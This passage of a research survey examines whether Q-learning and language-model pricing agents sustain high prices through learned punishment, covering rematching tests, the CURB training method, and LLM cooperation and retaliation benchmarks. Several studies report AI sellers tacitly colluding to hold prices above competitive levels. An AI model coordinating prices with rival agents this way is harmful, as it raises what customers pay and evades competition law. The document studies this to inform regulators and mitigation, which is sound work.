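Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each frozen seller with a scripted one that played grim trigger, and started both at a cooperative price so that nothing had set off the trigger yet. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained sellers undercut their new partner and lost its cooperation for good. If they had learned that undercutting brings punishment, we might expect them to have held back against any partner that punishes.

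The sellers clearly had no general rule against provoking a punisher. But a frozen seller can't find out whom it is facing, because it only looks up the last two prices in its table. Pairs had settled on different prices in training, so many sellers probably started this test in an unfamiliar situation. The result is better evidence of how narrow their learning was than of whether their original partners had deterred them.

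Sellers also did badly when matched with sellers from other training runs. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found in 2022 that, in a version of the market with 20 prices, frozen sellers matched this way fell back to the one-round equilibrium on average. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning each seller had adapted too closely to its training partner.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matches. They measured prices on a scale from 0, the one-round equilibrium price, to 1, the price that maximises joint profit. The average fell 80%, from 0.67 with the original partner to 0.13 with a new one. It was still only 0.14 when the sellers' original pairs had settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had left learning on when they rematched sellers in 2020, so the new pairs could gradually recover.

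The original partners' threats to each other could still be real despite this collapse, because players that follow strategies from two different good equilibria can end up punishing each other. Even two matching grim-trigger sellers would score badly on this test, because it averages over all 225 starting situations and they would keep prices high from only one.

The rematching results matter more for what a regulator could do. A new competitor, or a change in who competes with whom, would end the high prices, at least until the algorithms learned to coordinate again, which took tens of thousands of rounds in the 2020 experiment.

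### Why rarely visited entries leave openings

As exploration fades, two sellers spend nearly all their time at or near their usual prices, so their table entries for other situations keep their starting values or reflect only a handful of visits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute both the profitable deviations and the failure with new partners to this lack of experience.

A sound threat requires both sellers to have learned well. The punishing seller has to choose good replies in situations that rarely occur. If those replies are close to arbitrary, some sequence of prices will probably exploit them. But the other seller is unlikely to discover that sequence, because although it tries many single price cuts at random, it almost never makes the two particular random moves in a row that would reveal a profitable plan.

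Adding more prices should make this worse, because the same amount of exploration then has to cover more situations. On the scale from 0 to 1, average prices fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

Q-learners can learn a punishment that deters defection if the market is simple enough. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, where each seller's table has only eight entries, 41% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in another simplified market learned the same strategy. With 15 prices, almost none of the pairs in the 2026 tests had learned a punishment that deterred every deviation.

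Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that these sellers are in something like a self-confirming equilibrium, since their experience at their usual prices never contradicts what they have learned.

### Can prices stay high without any threat?

Learners with no memory can't retaliate, but they can still cooperate for long periods through the kind of cycle described earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) calls the process behind this cycle spontaneous coupling.

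Suppose two memoryless learners play the running prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.15. Each has an estimate of 10 for cooperating and 10.5 for defecting, so both defect. They earn only 1 point a round, so their estimates for defecting fall to about 9.9 after four rounds, and both switch to cooperating.

The estimate for cooperating is still 10 at that point because it dates from rounds in which both learners cooperated, and neither has cooperated since. Cooperating alone would now earn nothing, but once both switch, they earn 2 points a round, which confirms the estimate. They keep cooperating until one of them explores and finds that defecting against a cooperator earns 3, and then the cycle can start again.

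The learners explore independently, but their estimates of what each move earns rise and fall together because each learner's payoff depends on both learners' moves. This happens without either learner punishing the other. It requires estimates for rarely used moves to change more slowly than the others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the process disappears if the algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, which it can do if it has enough information to work out what its other moves would have earned.

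The high prices may not last forever even without such a change. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and some forms of price competition. They prove that, in the long run, memoryless Q-learners that keep exploring at a very low rate spend almost all their time in the one-round equilibrium. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

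Exploration causes much of the delay. Price wars lower the sellers' estimates for low prices, which moves the sellers towards equilibrium. When a seller later tries one of those prices at random, the update includes the high profits the seller expects afterwards, so the estimate rises again. Xu and Zhao found that the market settled much faster when they stopped at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices.

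The sellers in the 2026 tests remembered the last round, so these results don't apply to them directly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that correlated estimates may have kept those sellers' prices high too, but none of their tests isolates that process.

### Genuine or spurious collusion?

The strongest case for learned punishment comes from markets in which researchers varied the sellers' memory and patience. Calvano and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if rewards and punishments sustain them, and spurious collusion if the sellers have missed a chance to earn more. They compared the two in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who would pay up to 2. The lowest available price above cost was about 1.07.

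Some sellers explored at random, as in the main 2020 experiment. The others started with very high estimates for every price and made no random moves, as in the 2020 variant.

| Sellers | Random exploration | High starting estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Close to cost | High prices |
| One round of memory, low discount factor | Competitive prices | High prices |
| One round of memory, high discount factor | More than 80% of monopoly profit | High prices |

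Sellers with no memory can't punish, and sellers that ignore the future have no reason to fear punishment. So the high prices in the first two rows must be spurious. Sellers that explored at random charged high prices only when punishment was possible and the future mattered, and they retaliated when one of them was forced to cut its price. Calvano and colleagues conclude that these sellers had learned genuine collusion.

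But a higher discount factor can raise prices for other reasons. The long delays that Xu and Zhao found also grow with the discount factor, and their learners couldn't punish. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the share of pairs that reached a punishment equilibrium fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1, even though more patience should in theory make a threat more effective. This may be because the correct estimates become so large that sellers can't reach them before exploration fades.

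The effect of memory is harder to explain away, and it suggests that high prices depend on sellers reacting to each other's past prices, at least when they explore at random. But sellers can react to each other without making every deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence in their market incomplete because it deters a one-round price cut but not the best plan for deviating.

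Much of the dispute is therefore about which deviations a threat has to deter. In a Nash equilibrium it has to deter all of them, and by that standard nearly every pair in the 2026 tests fails. But a seller that tries a single price cut usually ends up worse off. Repeating the original test can't settle the dispute, since both sides agree on its result. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, replicated the 2020 experiment and again described the price war as a sophisticated punishment strategy.

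The 2026 tests also cover only Q-learning with tables, one model of customer demand and a discount factor of 0.95. Sellers that use neural networks might learn better replies to situations they rarely encounter.

Den Boer and colleagues separately question whether any of this matters to firms. They calculate that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 rounds contributes less than 0.1% of its discounted profit, but learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. The published version of *Artificial Collusion*, from June 2026, adds that both firms would have to adopt the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

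### Training sellers not to retaliate

If threats hold prices up, removing the threats should bring prices down. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, a paper from September 2026, proposes CURB, a method that tries to do this. CURB assumes that Q-learners with high prices have learned one of Abreu's simple penal codes. The paper describes this as a modelling assumption based on the 2020 results and doesn't prove it.

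CURB changes the sellers' training in two ways. First, it reduces a seller's reward for behaving differently after its rival defects than after its rival cooperates. CURB measures this difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the seller's action probabilities in the two cases. A grim-trigger player that always cooperates after cooperation and always defects after defection has a distance of 1. A player that forgives 30% of defections has a distance of 0.7, and one that ignores its rival's moves has a distance of 0. In the pricing experiments, CURB treats a price below the recent median as a defection.

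The paper proves that in a two-player game, a large enough penalty removes punishment from any penal code that could be a stable result of training. But both sellers might still charge high prices regardless of what the other does, which the second change is meant to prevent. Every 100 rounds, the method adds five invented experiences to each seller's training, in which the seller undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't respond.

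Without CURB, two sellers earned 88% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, averaged over 20 runs. With a penalty weight of 0.2, this fell to 0.3%, and prices were almost exactly at the one-round equilibrium. A weight of 0.05 made little difference. CURB also removed nearly all the extra profit with three sellers and in a market where firms choose quantities, but both cases needed a weight of 0.5. It substantially reduced collusion among sellers that used neural networks.

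The proof may apply to few of the sellers that Q-learning produces. It covers only penal codes, in which each seller plays a best response after every history. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in 1,024 in which both sellers played best responses even from their usual prices. CURB can still work on the others, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Tests of the two changes separately are more informative. With a weight of 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly. In another test, with a weight of 0.5, sellers trained with the penalty alone did not respond at all to a forced price cut. These results suggest that high prices can partly survive without retaliation, as critics of the punishment explanation would expect. But because the weights differed, the sellers in the first test may still have been retaliating.

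The invented experiences had almost no effect without the penalty, which favours the view that retaliation deters deviation. If prices stayed high only because nobody tried to undercut, examples of successful undercutting should have brought them down. Real retaliation may have taught the sellers that these examples were misleading, which would fit the finding that a one-round price cut rarely pays. Five examples every 100 rounds may also have been too few to matter without the penalty.

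A penalty on reacting to rivals could also discourage ordinary competition, since a seller that matches a rival's discount is reacting to it. And it could miss some high prices. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that algorithms can sustain high prices by punishing themselves, with strategies that don't depend on the rival's actions. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that ruling out threats would not always prevent high prices when sellers maximise their own revenue, because two pricing algorithms can be in equilibrium at close to the monopoly price even if neither contains a threat.

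## Do language-model agents cooperate and retaliate?

Q-learning sellers have to learn any retaliation from scratch, in one market and with one partner. A language model has already been trained on text about grudges, price wars and the prisoner's dilemma, so it could retaliate as early as the second round of its first game. Researchers have tested this by having models play each other, face scripted opponents and set prices.

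### What gets models to cooperate?

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with four other ways of making cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. These six played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games in every combination, three times each:

- Traveller's dilemma: two players each claim between $2 and $5, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets $2 more and the higher claimant $2 less, so it pays to undercut slightly.
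- Trust game: one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.
- Public goods game: each of three players can give up half a point to give the other two half a point each.

Under repetition, players kept the same partners, had an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players got new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records, and in one version also the records of those partners' earlier partners. A mediator follows a published plan and moves for anyone who delegates to it. A contract makes players pay each other amounts that depend on their moves. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

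The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
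| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition raised cooperation much more in the two-player games with two moves than in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the public goods game, a player that punishes a defector by no longer contributing also hurts the third player, which may have done nothing wrong. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, even when the games were repeated.

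The fuller records made the models cooperate slightly less often, although in theory players need such records to tell a cheat from someone who was punishing a cheat. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly.

The last column describes what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and shifted the shares towards the higher earners over 1,000 steps, keeping each model's behaviour fixed. Under repetition, nearly all play in the final mix was cooperative.

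These final mixes also contain some evidence of real punishment. In the traveller's dilemma, the surviving models always claimed $5 when they played each other. Any claim earns at least 4 points a round against partners who claim $5 whatever happens, but Qwen earned only 2.67 against the survivors, so they must have lowered their claims in response to its play. Qwen would have earned 5 by claiming $5 throughout. Similarly, in the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen earned between 1.24 and 1.31 a round against the final mix, whereas steady contributors would have earned 1.5.

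A judge model classified the reasons the models gave for their moves. Most reasons concerned the model's own payoff. When the game was repeated, the models also often discussed how to influence their partner or whether they could trust it. Explicit reciprocity was a less common reason and came mostly from Claude and from Gemini with reasoning.

### How do models respond to a partner's last move?

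Early results differed. In the experiment by Akata and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. According to Tewolde and colleagues' summary, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that other early models were more forgiving than people and less inclined to retaliate.

The models in CoopEval retaliated readily, defecting 80% to 100% of the time in the reputation games against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. A threat depends on how much better an agent treats cooperators than defectors, so punishing defectors isn't enough if cooperators also do badly.

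*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. The cooperation games usually lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated how many there would be. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' opponents included 13 scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls these two rates reciprocity and forgiveness.

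We can use the rates to work out how a partner should treat each model. The last two columns below give the partner's average payoff per round in a long prisoner's dilemma, assuming the model reacts only to the last move. The columns use Affonso's payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
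|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Steady cooperation is the best response to each of the first five models, and it also earns more than alternating between cooperation and defection. Defecting every time is better against the last three. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano defect whatever their partner does, while Llama cooperates slightly more often with partners that defect.

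The assumption that models react only to the last move is a strong one. Affonso's rates also combine ten games and many opponents. Against an opponent that always defects, every round after the first follows a defection, and refusing to cooperate in those rounds is sensible. A model could therefore forgive an isolated defection and still have a forgiveness rate near zero.

Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders whose behaviour is consistent with grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also never cooperates immediately after a defection. The two strategies differ in how they respond once the partner resumes cooperating, and these rates don't isolate that case. The larger models also played only one game against each opponent, so small differences between them mean little.

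Cooperation rates can change a lot from one model to the next. Across the cooperation games, OpenAI's small models fell from cooperating 50% of the time (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. Size matters too, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it would be risky to assume their successors behave the same way.

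Retaliation doesn't always support cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave 11 models the option of giving up points to punish each other in a game where they contributed to a common pool. Most did so in nearly every run. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most points on punishment (correlation −0.84), while the only two models that never punished kept their contributions steady. Falling contributions may have provoked the punishment rather than resulted from it, but there is no sign that it deterred anyone. This kind of punishment also takes points directly from the punisher, unlike a switch to defection.

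### Do they cooperate because of the future?

If the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, agents should cooperate less when they have less future cooperation to lose. The evidence for this is mixed.

The clearest support is that the CoopEval models mostly defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and mostly cooperated when the game was repeated. But the chance of another round made little difference. When Tewolde and colleagues set it to 70%, 80% and 90%, the average payoff on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84, respectively. They note that earlier studies of language models also found that it had little effect.

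This is only weak evidence against the theory, because all three values of δ are above 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger with these payoffs. The theory doesn't require players to cooperate more as δ rises further, although people usually do, as in the experiments by Kasberger and colleagues. A sharper test would use a value below 1/2, where no threat can make cooperation worthwhile, so any cooperation would have to have another cause.

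The reputation results are harder to reconcile with the theory. When players saw only their partners' own records, the average payoff fell from 0.54 at a 70% chance of another round to 0.32 at 90%. The higher chance of another round should have given them more reason to protect their reputations.

Nobody can punish a defection in a known last round. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, which was the last. It seems to cooperate only while its partner can still respond.

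Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, compared with the 10% to 20% that Affonso gives for people. The threat of punishment can't explain this, because no rounds remain in which to punish. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, or else doesn't reason backward from the end. The model does punish partners that defect by withdrawing cooperation, but it doesn't seem to need the same threat to cooperate itself. A partner that knew this could safely defect in the last round.

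*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed partners, who can retaliate, with partners that changed during the game. People cooperated more with fixed partners. The language models on average cooperated slightly less with them, and Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated nearly all the time in both conditions. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the average payoff was 0.77 with a fixed partner and about 0.4 with changing ones. Some models therefore seem to cooperate regardless of incentives, so a high rate of cooperation alone doesn't show that a model responds to them.

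### Fear of price wars

Language models can also keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. They prompted each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars and without telling it how demand worked or that its rival was software. The models quickly reached prices well above the one-round equilibrium. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that this also happens with GPT-5.2.

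To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked at the reasoning that the sellers wrote before choosing a price. One of their two prompts led to higher prices and more talk of avoiding price wars. They then reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a seller's reasoning with advice against price wars taken from another session. When the simulation continued, the seller chose substantially higher prices than before. This is unusually direct evidence that expecting a price war helps keep prices up.

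A seller's fear of retaliation is not evidence that its rival would retaliate. Two sellers could each avoid cutting prices for fear of a reaction that neither would carry out, which would be a self-confirming equilibrium. Fish and colleagues studied retaliation separately, using a statistical analysis of prices during ordinary play. After a rival charged a low price, sellers charged less for several rounds, though the effect faded. The response was stronger under the prompt that led to higher prices.

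This pattern could come from a punishment scheme, or from sellers following each other's prices without any strategic purpose. A correlation in ordinary play also doesn't establish that a price cut would have been unprofitable. The forced cuts in the Q-learning experiments tested this directly.

### High prices with little retaliation

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used a similar market and prompt but with four sellers and a mix of models. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its developer offered, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The one-round equilibrium price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05.

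The second column below gives the extra profit when all four sellers used the same model, on a scale from 0 (the one-round equilibrium) to 1 (the joint maximum). The other columns cover all markets in which the model appeared. An undercut here means a rival's price newly dropped at least a cent below the seller's.

| Model | Extra profit | Cuts price after an undercut, rounds 2–30 | Cuts price after an undercut, later rounds | Later rounds with any price change |
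|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 51% | 22% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 63% | 31% | 27% |
| GPT | −0.15 | 23% | 30% | 23% |

Claude and Gemini sellers earned the most and, once prices had settled, retaliated the least. They were more likely to cut their prices after an undercut than at other times, when they hardly ever changed them, but about 80% of undercuts brought no cut in the next round. Their stronger responses in the first 30 rounds may have already discouraged rivals from undercutting. The later responses are too rare to be much of a deterrent.

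GPT's score is negative because its sellers' average price, 2.62, was so high that they lost customers and earned less than they would have in the one-round equilibrium. The negative score doesn't mean that they competed.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers settled at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller had opened with. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 0.034 a round. Any one of them could have earned about 0.54 in a single round by cutting its price to 1.80. Even if the others had then competed for the rest of the game, it would have earned about 0.08 a round, more than twice what it was earning. Reverting to competition can't deter a seller from leaving a price that earns less than competition would. The sellers nevertheless described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

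Across Lee's models, mentions of price wars predicted prices poorly. The phrase appeared in 53% of DeepSeek's notes to itself and only 4% of Claude's, though Claude's own markets were much more profitable. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was in one. Lee's finding doesn't contradict the result from Fish and colleagues, who changed the reasoning of a single seller.

Lee also tested markets with different models, which showed who benefits when retaliation is weak. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini settled at an average price of 1.85 and DeepSeek at 1.79. This six-cent difference gave DeepSeek 0.87 on the profit scale and Gemini 0.59. Gemini could have matched the lower price but mostly kept its own unchanged. In general, the model that pulled prices up earned less than the models that charged slightly less.

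Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Extra profit averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But extra profit was only 0.02 when each of the four sellers used a different model. Including GPT usually kept prices from stabilizing. They became stable in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT and in 102 of the 120 without it.

### Do the results depend on the wording?

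A model's behaviour can change with seemingly irrelevant details of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit and stay competitive, and wrote these instructions as a short paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of rounds when the instructions were a paragraph and in 23% when they were a bullet list.

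They also varied how the prompt described the game and presented the history. The table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other.

| Model | Layout of the agent's instructions | Description of the game | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
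| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The bullet list changes the wording slightly as well as the layout. It makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, whereas in the paragraph "while staying competitive" qualifies an instruction to adjust the strategy. The simulation also recorded a defection whenever it couldn't read a reply after one retry, which could exaggerate the effect if one layout produced more unreadable replies. Still, few researchers would expect either of these to matter this much.

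Changing from a paragraph to bullets shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, but by 75 points against another copy of itself. Retaliation may be part of the reason. If both agents answer defection with defection, a slightly greater tendency to defect early on can lead to mutual defection for the rest of the game. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the change when they played themselves, while DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive.

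An open-ended repeated game can have many equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one is played. For a language model, the wording of the prompt could well determine it, so a percentage measured with one prompt doesn't describe the model in general. Fish and colleagues similarly found that prices depended on a few lines of the instructions.

The objection is weaker against comparisons that keep the prompt style fixed. CoopEval used a standard format for all its arrangements, so an odd phrase is unlikely to explain why the same models defected in a single round and cooperated under repetition, though it could still change the size of the gap. Affonso randomised the labels and the order of the moves, but did not run the planned tests of different goals and cover stories at scale.

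In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper based on the same simulations, Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more of these checks. Someone who claims that cooperation is a stable strategic equilibrium, for instance, should test several models, varying the layout of the instructions and the description of the game for each. For retaliation, the researcher would check how much more often a model cooperates after cooperation than after defection. That difference could stay large enough to deter defection even if the model's overall cooperation rate changed a lot, or it could disappear under some wordings and remove the deterrent.

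## How do language-model agents revise their view of a partner?

Suppose an agent starts a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an unfamiliar partner. The partner has a 90% chance of being a cooperator, which defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, and a 10% chance of being an exploiter, which defects in 90% of rounds whatever the agent does. A defection is 18 times as likely from an exploiter (0.9/0.05 = 18), so under Bayes' rule each defection multiplies the odds of an exploiter by 18. One defection raises those odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and a second raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%.

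The agent's best choice at that point depends on the payoffs and on how a cooperator reacts to defection. The table uses the running payoffs with δ = 0.8 and assumes that a cooperator defects forever once the agent has defected. It compares defecting from now on with cooperating now and playing optimally afterwards.

| Defections so far | Probability of an exploiter | Value of cooperating now | Value of defecting from now on |
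|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| One | 0.67 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Two | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

After one defection, the partner is probably an exploiter, but cooperating once more is still slightly better for the agent than stopping. Doing so with an exploiter loses the agent only one point, and the partner's next move is strong evidence of whether it is one. If the partner cooperates, the probability that it is an exploiter falls to 0.17, and if it defects again, the agent should stop cooperating.

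A good record should buy a lot of patience. If the partner cooperates in the first three rounds and then defects, the probability of an exploiter is only 0.2%, and it takes four defections in a row to push it above 90%. (This assumes that partners never change type. An agent whose partner might receive a software update overnight should give old rounds less weight.)

### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

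Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement of Bayesian reasoning called the martingale property. When a Bayesian agent imagines more data drawn from its own forecast, the forecast should not change on average. An agent that imagines its next 25 rounds with a partner has learned nothing new, so on average it should trust the partner as much as before.

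In one test, models saw 50 coin flips and continued the sequence many times. Continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception, but continuations of 100 flips strayed more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, are old now, and they produced the data without reasoning first.

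Reasoning can make language models much more accurate at updating their beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models classify invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments, and told them all the relevant probabilities. Five open models that answered without reasoning gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than exact Bayesian updating would. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian result throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with reasoning alone, but came close to the right answer once it could run Python code.

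The two-type problem above is much easier than this, so a current reasoning model should easily reach 0.67 and 0.97 if given the numbers. But agents aren't given the error rates of real partners. Inferring a partner's type may also not be enough to predict what it will do. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at inferring hidden quantities but not reliably better at using them to predict what would happen next.

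A model's answers are also less consistent when an agent asks for them in separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing various thresholds. When they asked in separate chats, the answers usually broke a basic law of probability in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the time, and Gemma 4 31B failed in one scenario out of 30. An agent that asks in one call whether its partner will cooperate and in another whether it will defect could get two probabilities that add up to more than 1.

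### How much is a long record worth?

Two agents might both expect a partner to cooperate 75% of the time, one after four rounds and the other after 64. A run of defections should lower the first agent's estimate much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in language models using coin tosses. The models received either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The study used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how much weight it had given the earlier evidence, measured in tosses. A Bayesian would give that evidence the weight of 64 tosses in both cases.

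Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, answering without reasoning, gave the record as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest did.

Errors of this size would matter in a repeated game. Suppose a partner cooperates in 48 of the first 64 rounds, then in only 4 of the next 16. An agent that gives the first 64 rounds their proper weight now expects cooperation about 65% of the time. If it counted them as only 9 rounds, it would expect 43% and might give up on the partner too soon. If it counted them as 151, it would expect 70% and would be slow to notice that the partner had changed.

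Reasoning also largely removes the difference in weight between a summary and the full record. When three of the models wrote out the old counts and added the new ones before answering, they treated the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms at close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record. An agent that summarizes its memory of a partner may therefore become more or less forgiving, although nobody seems to have repeated this coin-toss test in a game, where a partner can retaliate.

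*Sticky Collusion* (2026) finds that established collusion between agents can outlast the incentive that produced it, and that this persistence depends on what the agents remember.

### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

A model could state the right probability but not use it when choosing a move. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for this in four medical tasks. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of an illness in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. If the stated probability captured everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis would not predict who was ill any better than the probability alone.

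Adding the diagnosis improved the predictions in all 16 combinations of model and task, so the models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out. This omission was small for the stronger models. The diagnosis reduced the average squared prediction error by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

More recent evidence is more favourable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases. One set of cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy in the group. The models estimated how likely a particular player was to be the werewolf and made decisions, such as whether to vote that player out. For the strongest models, a single number representing the model's degree of belief predicted both kinds of answer well.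 A probability obtained by asking the model once retained more than 90% of that predictive power.

Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, showed little of this inconsistency.

A model's reasoning adds some randomness to its judgments. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of an agent can therefore read the same history and form different views of the partner.

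Even an agent with a settled belief may not choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Kang cites *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) as evidence that language models' risky choices depart substantially from expected-utility maximisation and differ widely between prompts and types of model. Kang uses this evidence to justify studying agents that sample a hypothesis.

Data from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) suggest that some recent models come close to maximising expected value in simple cases. When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount, GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and 3% of those with a lower one. The older GPT-4o mini took 83% and 54%. But when the two options had equal expected value, every model except GPT-4o mini usually declined the gamble, accepting it 14% to 38% of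 the time.

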